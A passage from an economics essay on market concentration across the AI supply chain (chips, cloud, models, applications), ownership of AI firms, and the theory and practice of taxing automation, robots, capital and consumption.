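A small firm that rents AI avoids the cost of developing it but depends on its suppliers. A single chatbot reply may involve one company that designed the chip, another that runs the data centre, a third that trained the model, and a fourth that built the application the customer sees. These are separate markets, and a company with great power in one may have little in another.

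Akimitsu compares the markets using a concentration index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared) and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Market | Largest suppliers | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | one firm, 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
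| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models on one platform | one firm, 19% | 1,149 |

The figure for AI chips is a minimum, calculated from the leader's share alone. The model figure is for July 2026 and the others are for 2025.

### Chips

Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, doubled its revenue from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it charged about four times its direct costs. Overhead explains little of this gap, since operating expenses were only $9.2 billion and operating profit was 67% of sales.

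Part of this profit rewards risks that investors took years ago, and part may come from scarcity. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI. If scarcity is the main cause, the margin should shrink as production catches up. So far it has risen slightly, from 73.4% a year earlier, but demand has also grown quickly.

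Nvidia's competitors are expanding. Google develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The drop could reflect competition or just higher costs.

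All these chip designers need the same few suppliers. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which secures its production but may leave less capacity for rivals. A chain of powerful suppliers can also be worse for customers than a single monopolist, because each company adds a margin to the previous one's price.

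### Cloud computing, models and applications

Cloud customers can use specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius as well as the three largest companies. Buyers outside the largest cloud companies appear to be catching up. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, which implies that their share of its data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. This is only a rough sign of competition between clouds, because the group includes companies that buy chips for their own use. The specialists also still depend on Nvidia, while Google can use its own chips.

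The market for models looks the most open. Akimitsu's figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of usage there in July 2026, and American models for 33%. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

OpenRouter probably makes the market look more competitive than it is, because it attracts customers who like to switch and leaves out people who subscribe directly to a chatbot. It also measures usage rather than revenue. If two companies each process half of all text, but one charges $1 per unit and the other $10, the index is 5,000 by usage but about 8,350 by revenue, because the second company receives 91% of the revenue.

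Applications are the easiest market to enter, because a start-up can build one on a rented model. Reaching customers is harder. Google can put AI answers at the top of its search results, and Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that people already use. In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, including its AI features, which allows the authority to consider stricter rules. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes that decision among thousands of relationships collected from public documents. Its map covers about 9,700 organisations, with Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic the best connected. However, the number of connections doesn't measure market share, and the search began with 36 model developers, so it finds more about large developers than about small applications.

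### Why the model market might concentrate

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that the market for models tends towards concentration. Barr summarised the second paper in his July speech.

Their argument begins with economies of scale. If a model costs $2 billion to train, training costs $20 per customer if there are 100 million customers, but $200 if there are 10 million. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can write software, translate letters and answer customers' questions. A company that sells only translations has to recover the whole cost of its model from translations.

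Training costs may also keep rising as the market grows, as in Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales, so the fixed part has probably grown less than the total.

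Data can strengthen the leader's position too. A developer with many users sees more of its model's mistakes and can use them to train the next version, which then attracts more users.

The newest part of the argument is that AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leading developer doubles the capability of its models every year and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader's models are then 41% more capable. If AI speeds up research so much that both companies double capability every three months, the leader's models are four times as capable, even though the rival is still only six months behind. Customers then have a much stronger reason to prefer the leader.

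Barr said the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", though he presented a market dominated by a few firms as a scenario, not a prediction. At the other extreme, he said, AI might become a cheap commodity.

### Imitation and switching

Competitors have so far caught up quickly with the leading AI models. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A developer therefore cannot profit for long from the same level of capability. It has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as software that fits better into a customer's work.

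How much this limits the leaders depends on what customers need. Last year's model may be good enough to translate a menu, but a bank looking for security flaws may pay a great deal for the newest one. The market could be competitive for routine work and concentrated for the hardest tasks.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives another reason why open models may threaten the leading companies less than they appear to. The leaders also learn to provide older levels of performance more cheaply, so an open model has to compete with their current low prices. This is a good reason to doubt that open models will take most of the leaders' business, but the leaders may still be unable to charge what they like, since a company that raised its price for routine work could lose that work to a free model.

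Many companies still develop advanced models. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 contains 164 frontier models, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Its concentration index by developer is only about 490, but the index counts every model equally, including those that few people use.

Large customers have also avoided depending on one supplier. OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's, and Cen and colleagues quote an April 2026 description of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as "transactional, not exclusive". Switching models is easy while a model only takes in and returns text, but it becomes harder once a company has spent months testing its procedures with one model and has given that model access to its records.

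Open models may soon depend more on Nvidia, the dominant chip company. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share such models. Nvidia has good reason to keep open models widely available, because cheap models increase demand for chips. But it could favour models that run best on its own hardware.

The evidence therefore supports Korinek and Vipra's concern much better for chips than for models. The model market has several strong competitors, and Korinek and Vipra mainly give reasons why that might not last.

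### Falling prices with few sellers

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

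The rate at which AI prices fall varies a lot with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. All of them show rapid decline, which seems hard to reconcile with monopoly.

Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, because it can earn more by selling to additional customers. Suppose a task costs a company 10 cents and it charges 12 cents, a markup of 1.2. A year later, its cost is 13 times lower, at 0.77 cents. If the company has since driven out its rivals and tripled its markup to 3.6, it still charges only 2.8 cents. Customers pay 77% less than before, but with the old markup they would have paid 92% less.

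Both models in the science example came from OpenAI, so the fall in price didn't require a new company to enter the market. Competition may still have pushed OpenAI to lower its prices. Chips are a clearer example of falling prices alongside market power. Computing has become much cheaper, yet Nvidia still keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after direct costs.

Roodman's figure also tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, whereas many customers move to better models as they appear. Their bills can rise even while last year's performance becomes almost free. A supplier's price relative to its costs is therefore a better guide to its market power than how fast the price falls.

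### When a monopolist sells the AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build the AI. Some workers, such as customer-service staff, do tasks that AI can do equally well. Others, such as engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. Firms will not pay replaceable workers more than the price of AI that does the same work, so these workers' wages fall as AI gets cheaper.

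A monopolist raises the price of AI by producing less of it. This slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages, but it also reduces total output and the demand for engineers. The table is calculated from the model with the settings that Jackson and Kanik use in their simulations. It assumes that AI is four times as productive as the minimum at which firms start using it, and output before AI is set to 100.

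| Income | Before AI | Competitive AI industry | AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Workers who can build AI | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Monopolist | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 119 |

The monopoly lowers labour's share of income from 100% to 90%, yet the workers who lose most from AI are better off than under competition. Labour's share is 100% under competition only because the model has no capital, so the table shows the effect of market power, not the full effect of automation. Both engineers and replaceable workers could do better under competition if the government moved income from the engineers to the replaceable workers, because total output is higher. Even a 100% tax on the monopolist's profit of 12 would not cover the replaceable workers' loss of 15.

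Athey and Scott Morton (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about high AI prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. They consider a country that buys AI from a foreign company with market power. The company can charge each firm an access fee and a fee for each unit of use.

In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a firm either adopts AI fully or not at all. A firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers, who then look for jobs in the rest of the economy and push down wages there. If the supplier later raises the price of AI a little, firms keep using it, so the lost jobs don't return. But the products made with AI become more expensive, and fewer firms can afford to make them. They call this "double harm" because displaced workers lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises.

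They express the effect on a country's welfare as the product of three ratios:

**new welfare ÷ old welfare = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (new income ÷ old income)**

Here α is the share of spending on products made with AI, F is a firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Costs and incomes are measured relative to prices in the rest of the economy. The first ratio represents cheaper production, and the second represents the loss of variety as fewer firms enter. The third includes the fees that leave the country.

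Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 5. If competition kept AI cheap, with no access fee, unit costs might fall by 40% and income by 5%. Welfare would then rise by about 23%. If a monopolist set prices so that unit costs fell by only 20%, with an access fee of a quarter of F, and income fell by 10%, welfare would fall by 2%, even though AI had made production cheaper.

Firms can go back to the old method, which limits the supplier's power. As more of them adopt AI, unskilled wages fall and the old method becomes cheaper, so the supplier has to offer a better deal. In most cases it charges the highest combination of fees that firms will accept. If a regulator caps only one fee, the supplier can raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. Open models could also limit the fees by giving firms another option.

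The two papers reach different conclusions about displaced workers mainly because they make different assumptions about how firms respond to the price of AI. In Jackson and Kanik's model, firms use fewer AI systems and more people when AI gets slightly more expensive. In Athey and Scott Morton's, firms have already reorganised and will not rehire anyone unless the price rises a lot. The first assumption seems more realistic for a call centre that divides its calls between people and software, and the second for one that has closed its offices.

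Depending on who controls it, a supplier might also choose not to charge the most profitable price. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that an AI company that values people's welfare as well as profit should charge less, closer to its marginal cost. They also calculate that a company that wants to protect jobs should, in the short run, charge more than the most profitable price, especially if its AI replaces low-paid workers.

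### Who owns the suppliers

Market power determines how much profit a company makes, and that profit goes to whoever owns the company. Nvidia's net income in the October quarter was $65.3 billion. If its shares were distributed in the same way as American households' holdings of all publicly traded shares, about $35 billion would belong to the richest 1% and $0.65 billion to the poorest half. The actual split is different because foreigners and institutions also hold shares.

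Suppose a court split Nvidia into three equal companies and gave every shareholder stock in all three. The concentration index for AI chips would drop by about two-thirds, but at first everyone would still own the same share of the industry. If competition then reduced chip prices, these shareholders would lose and the chip companies' customers would gain. Those customers are mostly large technology companies, so much of the gain might initially go to their shareholders, who often own stock in the chip companies too.

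The companies also own parts of each other. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and news reports in February 2026 said that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. Such a deal can cost a chip supplier less than it seems. If OpenAI spent all $20 billion on Nvidia's chips, they would cost Nvidia about $5 billion to make at its current margin, and Nvidia would still hold a $20 billion stake. But if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, it would be giving up the full $20 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most investment links in Cen and colleagues' data. A simple count of AI companies may therefore exaggerate how independent they are.

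Votes can be even more concentrated than shares. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described its voting arrangements that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their joint company.

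Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce their voting power. A founder with 2% of the company, for example, would keep a claim to 0.4% of its profits and the same influence over its decisions. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

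Public investors could therefore own most of Anthropic and still lose almost every vote. If pension funds bought the shares, millions of people would receive part of the profits, but the founders and the trust would decide what to charge for AI and how much of the profits to reinvest.

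## Tax theory: when a tax on automated production is justified

People who own no shares in Nvidia or Anthropic can still receive part of the gains from automation if the government taxes those gains and spends the money on everyone. The phrase "tax on productivity" could describe several such taxes, which have very different effects.

### What a tax on productivity could mean

The firm in the earlier example has £400 of capital and £100 of value added, made up of £60 for wages, £11 for replacing equipment, £20 of normal return and £9 of pure profit. The table shows five ways to raise £3 a year from it.

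| What the government taxes | Amount | Rate that raises £3 | What the tax discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and other capital | £400 | 0.75% | using capital |
| Output | £100 | 3% | producing, with people or machines |
| Normal return | £20 | 15% | saving and investing |
| Pure profit | £9 | 33% | nothing, if the government measures it correctly |
| Consumption | £89 | 3.4% | working to earn money to spend |

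Consumption here is output minus the £11 of new equipment. The tax on capital and the tax on the normal return are equivalent, since 0.75% of £400 and 15% of £20 are both £3. A robot tax is a narrower version of these, and firms can avoid it by buying other kinds of machine. A tax on productivity itself, meaning output per worker, would be worse than any of these, because a firm could reduce its tax bill by wasting its employees' time.

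### The case against taxing machines

The main argument against taxing machines comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. The theorem implies that a government should not tax intermediate goods, which are things firms buy to make other things, even if all its other taxes distort people's choices (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, *Should Robots Be Taxed?*).

Suppose a task costs £10 when a person does it and £8 when a robot does. A £3 tax on the robot raises its cost to £11, so the firm keeps the person and the government collects nothing. The economy loses the £2 it would have gained from automation, provided the worker would have found something equally useful to do. With the right taxes on wages and consumer goods, the government could instead let the firm automate, compensate the worker out of the gain and have money left over.

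The theorem assumes competitive markets and a government with enough separate taxes to change every relative price. Such a government could tax a bookkeeper and a nurse at different rates even when both earn £30,000. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn and hardly ever on their job.

That restriction alone doesn't justify a robot tax. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that the government should still leave production undistorted if workers are perfect substitutes, so that one skilled person always does the work of, say, two unskilled people. Their relative wages are then fixed, so taxing machines cannot change them. But Naito showed in 1999 that the result can fail when different workers do different kinds of work. If robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, a robot tax narrows the pre-tax pay gap between them.

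A narrower wage gap makes it easier to redistribute. Suppose routine workers earn £15 an hour, non-routine workers earn £30, and the government tops up the pay of anyone who earns £600 a week. A routine worker earns that in 40 hours and a non-routine worker in 20. If the top-up is generous, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify, so the government has to keep it low. If a robot tax changes the wages to £16 and £29, the routine worker needs 37.5 hours and the non-routine worker almost 21. Non-routine workers then have less reason to cut their hours, so the government can raise the top-up. The best robot tax balances this benefit against the loss of efficiency in production.

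Bill Gates has proposed a robot tax to replace the tax that displaced workers no longer pay on their wages. The tax has a different purpose in Rebelo and colleagues' model, where automation raises total tax revenue.

### How large a robot tax, and for how long

Rebelo and colleagues define a robot as any input that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones. In their model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. Helping today's older routine workers therefore doesn't affect anyone's choice of career, but the same help for future workers would lead too many to choose routine jobs. In the 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade, 0.6% in the decade after that, and zero once the older workers have retired. After its 2017 reform, the American tax system already taxed robots at an effective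 rate of about 1.8%.

The end date depends on young people being able to train for something else. Slavík and Yazici, whose model leaves out both this choice and technical progress, found that the best tax on equipment rises over time and is highest in the long run. If AI also took over non-routine work, young people might have no safer occupation to choose, which would weaken the case for ending the tax. The case for having a robot tax would also be weaker, because the tax would no longer narrow the pay gap in the same way.

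The government also has to keep its word. In 2050 there will again be older routine workers who cannot retrain, and a government that cares about them will want to bring the tax back. If young people expect that, fewer of them will train for non-routine jobs.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from evidence on how robots have changed wages at different points in the income distribution, so they don't have to model what robots do. They consider a small increase in the robot tax, combined with a change in the income tax that leaves people at every point in the distribution as well off as before. If the government has money left over after both changes, the robot tax was too low. Because the distribution stays the same, the method requires no view on how much inequality is acceptable.

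Their April 2022 draft gives a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%, based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence from the United States. The published study gives 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Should we tax robots?*. A similar calculation for Chinese imports gives tariffs of at most about 0.1%. Imports and robots had similar effects on wages, but imports are a much larger part of the American economy, so each dollar of imports widened pay gaps less.

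The best robot tax may shrink as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on inequality. Costinot and Werning also prove that technical progress is as welcome with these limited taxes as it would be if the government could redistribute perfectly, so the tax does not imply that governments should discourage invention.

Two other models give a different reason for a tax, or even favour a subsidy. Uwe Thuemmel's model divides non-routine jobs into cognitive and manual ones. If routine workers earn more than manual workers but less than professionals, a robot tax that raises routine pay narrows the gap with professionals but widens the gap with manual workers. Firooz and colleagues report that in this model the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them only once they are cheap enough. Because the policy depends on the price of robots, it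 has no fixed end date.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2022), give a reason to tax automation that does not depend on concern about inequality. Workers displaced by automation need time to move into other occupations, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Much of the gain from automation comes later, once these workers are productive again. Firms weigh present costs against future gains at the market interest rate and ignore how badly displaced workers need money now, so they automate too quickly. This justifies slowing automation during the transition, but not a permanent tax.

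A tax of a few per cent would change few decisions about whether to automate. If a worker costs £10 per task, a 5% tax raises the cost of an £8 robot to £8.40, and the firm still uses the robot. The same tax raises the cost of a £9.70 robot to about £10.19, so the firm keeps the worker, and the economy loses only 30p per task. A small tax therefore mainly stops the "so-so technologies" that Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about.

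### When the firms that automate have market power

The case for a robot tax weakens when large firms have market power, because such firms already produce too little in order to keep their prices high. Suppose a large automated firm makes a unit for £7, a small firm makes one for £10, and both sell at £11. An extra sale by the large firm is worth £4 more to the customer than it costs to make, compared with £1 for the small firm. If a robot tax moves a sale from the large firm to the small one, the customer pays the same but the economy uses £3 more of labour and materials.

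For this reason, the best policy in Firooz and colleagues' model of robots is a subsidy. It can't be too large, because the firms that expand also charge the highest markups, and the harm from a higher average markup eventually outweighs the gain in productivity. In the long run, the best subsidy is 1.41% of the value of robots, and it benefits people as much as a 4.23% increase in consumption. But people first have to consume less and work more while the economy builds the extra robots. With this transition included, the best subsidy is 0.64%, and the benefit is equivalent to only a 0.43% increase in consumption.

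These rates apply to the value of all robots every quarter, whereas the robot taxes above apply once, at purchase, so the lower rates do not necessarily mean a lighter tax. For a robot that loses its value steadily over ten years, 0.64% a quarter adds up to about 13% of the purchase price, and 1.41% to about 29%.

In a later model, Firooz and colleagues find that the best AI policy is to subsidise firms that use it by about 3% of their revenue, with a benefit equivalent to 0.35% of consumption. If firms can improve AI with their own data, the best subsidy rises to 4%. In this model a tax on AI users would raise concentration at first, probably because smaller users would give up AI before the largest ones did. These results compare only long-run positions and leave out the transition between them, which removed nine-tenths of the benefit in the robot model.

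Both models treat all households as one, so they leave out the pay gaps that justify a robot tax. They also cannot show that part of a subsidy might end up as profit for the owners of large firms. Their results in favour of subsidies therefore don't prove that a robot tax would be a mistake. Firooz and colleagues conclude more modestly that the best robot tax would probably be smaller in a model with both inequality and market power than in other studies.

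### Who pays a tax on capital

A tax of a few per cent on robots would raise little money. To pay for large transfers, a government would need a broader tax, such as one on all capital income, and economists disagree about who would bear it.

Albrecht argues that workers would. Suppose savers require a return of 5% after tax, however much capital already exists. If the government taxes capital income at 20%, the return before tax has to rise to 6.25%. Savers invest less until machines become scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and earn less. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, a small tax changes wages as follows:

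**percentage fall in wages = (capital share ÷ labour share) × percentage rise in the pre-tax return**

The next table shows the effects of the 20% tax in an economy where capital's share of income starts at 40% and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is one. It leaves out depreciation for simplicity.

| Percentage of original output | Amount of capital stays the same | Savers insist on 5% after tax |
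|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Change in wages | 0 | −8.3 |
| Workers' net gain if they receive all the revenue | +8.0 | −1.4 |

If savers require a 5% return after tax, workers lose in the long run even when the government gives them all the revenue. At first, the owners of existing machines bear the tax. Workers' losses grow as equipment wears out and firms don't replace it, which would happen quickly for AI hardware.

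Albrecht adds that easier substitution between capital and labour would increase workers' losses, because firms would shed more capital. The formula only partly supports this, since it does not include σ, the elasticity of substitution. For a given capital share, a higher σ reduces output and tax revenue but has no further effect on the wage. A higher σ hurts workers mainly if it has already raised the capital share. At a capital share of 70%, the same tax would eventually lower wages by about 41%.

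Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax discourages saving, and they expect it to do more damage under full automation, because growth would then depend on accumulating capital. If the tax reduced growth from 10% a year to 8%, the economy after 37 years would be about half as large as it would have been without the tax. They would still impose a steeply progressive tax, because they see almost no other way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Someone who owns nothing may be better off with a share of the smaller economy.

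They disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. Albrecht considers the decades when most people still live on wages, while Trammell and Patel consider an economy in which wages hardly matter. But Albrecht also identifies a tension in their argument. They expect inequality to grow because capital accumulates so readily, yet a capital tax falls on owners only if the supply of capital responds little to lower returns.

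This objection is strongest against a flat tax. If the government taxed only the largest fortunes, pension funds and small savers could gradually replace the rich as owners without any fall in wages, as long as these savers were willing to supply enough capital at 5%.

Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns a 5% annual return and reinvests all of it in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxing country after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes a year at most. An agreement among all countries would prevent this, but Albrecht points out that savers could still consume more and invest less.

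Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than a yearly tax on capital would. Trammell and Patel note that around half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend.

### Why pure profit is different

A tax on pure profit need not lower wages, because investors would have supplied the capital without that profit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe a cash-flow tax that would in theory fall only on this part of capital income. Under this tax, a firm deducts the whole cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest on its loans.

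Suppose the tax rate is 40% and investors require a 5% return. A firm that invests £100 saves £40 in tax immediately, so its investors put in only £60. If the investment pays an ordinary £105 a year later, the government takes £42, which is the £40 plus 5% interest, so it gains nothing from the normal return. The investors receive £63, which is 5% more than they put in. If the investment pays £120, the government takes £48 and gains £6, which is 40% of the £15 of pure profit.

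This tax would not make a monopolist raise its price either, since the price that maximizes its profit also maximizes the 60% it keeps. But the monopolist would have no reason to lower its price, so customers would still pay too much, and the government would take part of the profit. More competition would help customers directly and leave less profit to tax.

Pure profit is hard to recognise. Suppose investors put £10 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth pays out £115 million. The investors have earned 15% overall, which may be no more than they required for the risk. A tax that ignored the nine failures would treat most of the £115 million as excess profit. At 40%, it could take about £41 million and leave the investors with less than they had put in. The cash-flow tax avoids this only if the government also pays firms for their losses, which is hard in practice.

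Taxing the profits from successful products raises a similar problem. A surprise tax on Nvidia's profit would come too late to affect the research that led to its chips, but it could discourage other companies from taking similar risks. Economists also disagree about how much pure profit has risen, so a government could not be sure how much a tax on it would raise.

Scarce natural assets are a safer target, because nobody can respond to the tax by producing less land. Besides land, Korinek and Lockwood mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can replicate. If the government cannot distinguish such assets from ordinary capital, they find that it should tax both more heavily than it would ordinary capital alone. The revenue is limited, though, because a tax that takes more than land earns makes the land worthless to its owner, and natural resources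 currently account for only about 5% of the world's income.

### Taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share falls. Unlike a tax on the normal return, a constant consumption tax does not make saving less rewarding. With a 25% consumption tax, £100 buys £80 of goods today. If the owner saves the £100 at 5%, it buys £84 of goods next year, which is 5% more. A 20% tax on capital income would reduce that gain to 4%.

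The 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. The tax on existing wealth is partly why it is efficient, since people cannot undo saving they have already done. It is also a reason to object, because retired people who paid income tax throughout their careers would pay again when they spent their savings. If they expected further increases, they would have reason to spend sooner.

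Taxes on wages can't do the job once labour's share is small. Let α be the capital share and ε the percentage by which people work more when their take-home wage rises by 1%. For a given amount of capital, Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from taxing wages is

**maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))**

The numerator is labour's share, the only income available to tax. The denominator accounts for people working less when the tax rises. The table sets ε at 0.5.

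| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

American taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of output. By this formula, wage taxes alone could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. The government might still collect more money, because 9.5% of an economy that had grown sixfold is more than 46% of the original one. But its revenue would be much smaller relative to capital owners' incomes.

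An American consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all existing taxes. It could still be progressive if the government paid everyone the same amount from the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood find that in the extreme case of an economy without labour, a very high consumption tax with equal payments could bring everyone's consumption close to the same level without discouraging investment. In practice, high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home.

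Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return only when the consumption tax reaches such limits and wealth is still very unequal. A small capital tax is then worthwhile because the harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. The first percentage point redistributes about as much as the tenth but does far less damage to saving.

Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would not distort saving in a fully automated economy. They object that it would leave the same few people owning the machines. The rich might also wait to spend until a later government lowered the rate.

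The same reasoning can guide taxes on AI itself. A token tax, charged on the units of text that AI models process, is a consumption tax when a family pays it to plan a holiday with a chatbot, but an input tax when a hospital pays it to summarise patients' notes. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses, much as a value-added tax does. They treat taxes on robots and computing hardware as capital taxes, to be used mainly if consumption taxes fall short. One exception comes from Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that taxing machines that replace people can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. This helps only while labour still has substantial value.

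Consumption taxes would also fail if AI systems kept most of what they produced for their own purposes. For this more speculative case, Korinek and Lockwood compare the economy's capital to a growing tree and ask what share of it people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, that share equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. It is about 11% under a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, with capital growing by 20% a year before tax.

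### Choices that no model can make

The 4% figure depends on an ethical choice about future generations. Discounting at 4% a year means well-being a century from now counts for less than 2% as much as well-being today. People who care more about their descendants should harvest less and let the capital grow.

Rebelo and colleagues' declining robot tax raises a similar question within a single lifetime. By design, routine workers who chose their occupation before automation get more help than those who choose it later. Some would consider this fair because the younger workers were warned. Others would say that someone who could not manage the training needs just as much help.

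Costinot and Werning can calculate a robot tax without judging inequality only because they hold the distribution of well-being fixed. Their method cannot determine how equal that distribution should be. Korinek and Lockwood do make a judgement, because their main calculations count everyone's well-being equally, so an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Someone who believes that inventors have a right to what they create would reject that starting point, and estimates of how savers respond to taxes could not settle the disagreement.

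These models also treat work as a burden people accept for pay. If a job also gives people friends, structure or self-respect, a higher robot tax might be worth some lost output. But that argument applies only to work people would miss, and many of the jobs machines take over are dull or dangerous.

Finally, people may care who owns the machines even when everyone can consume the same amount. A country could equalise consumption by taxing a few owners heavily, or by spreading ownership among all its citizens. The two arrangements would rank equally in models that measure only consumption and work. Meade would have preferred the second because property gives people independence.

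## Tax proposals and what practice shows

Even without a robot tax, an American employer's tax bill depends on whether a person or a machine does the work. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that taxes took 25.5% of what employers spent on labour in the 2010s, or 33.5% counting the welfare benefits people lose when they find work. Taxes took about 10% of the return on equipment and software, down from about 20% in 2000.

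### What workers and machines pay now

The gap in costs is wider than these rates suggest, because the labour tax applies to all of a worker's pay and the capital tax only to the return left after depreciation. At a labour tax rate of 25.5%, an employer has to spend about $40 for a worker to receive $30. If owners require a return of 4.3% after tax, $1,000 of equipment that loses 13.9% of its value each year, the average rate that Acemoglu and colleagues use, costs $182 a year without the capital tax and $187 with it.

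About half of the fall in the tax rate on capital came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit. The sooner the firm can deduct the cost, the more the deduction is worth. A 2017 law let firms deduct the whole cost immediately, which lowered the rate on equipment and software to about 5%, but the share they could deduct immediately fell to 40% by 2025. A second law restored the full deduction that year and made it permanent. The table shows the effect on new corporate investment, from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Each rate is the share of an investment's lifetime return that goes to tax, and a negative rate is a subsidy.

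| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

Because firms can also deduct interest, equipment bought entirely with borrowed money has a marginal effective tax rate of −21.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025). If savers require a 5% return after tax, this equipment has to earn only 4.1% before tax, compared with 5.5% for equipment funded by shareholders.

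These changes probably speed up automation less than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law lowered the overall cost of using business capital by 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. The law may affect concentration more. A profitable company that spends $100 million on machines saves $21 million in tax immediately. A start-up without profits must keep its deduction until it owes tax. If that takes five years and its investors require a 10% annual return, the same deduction is worth $13 million today.

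### Should machines pay more?

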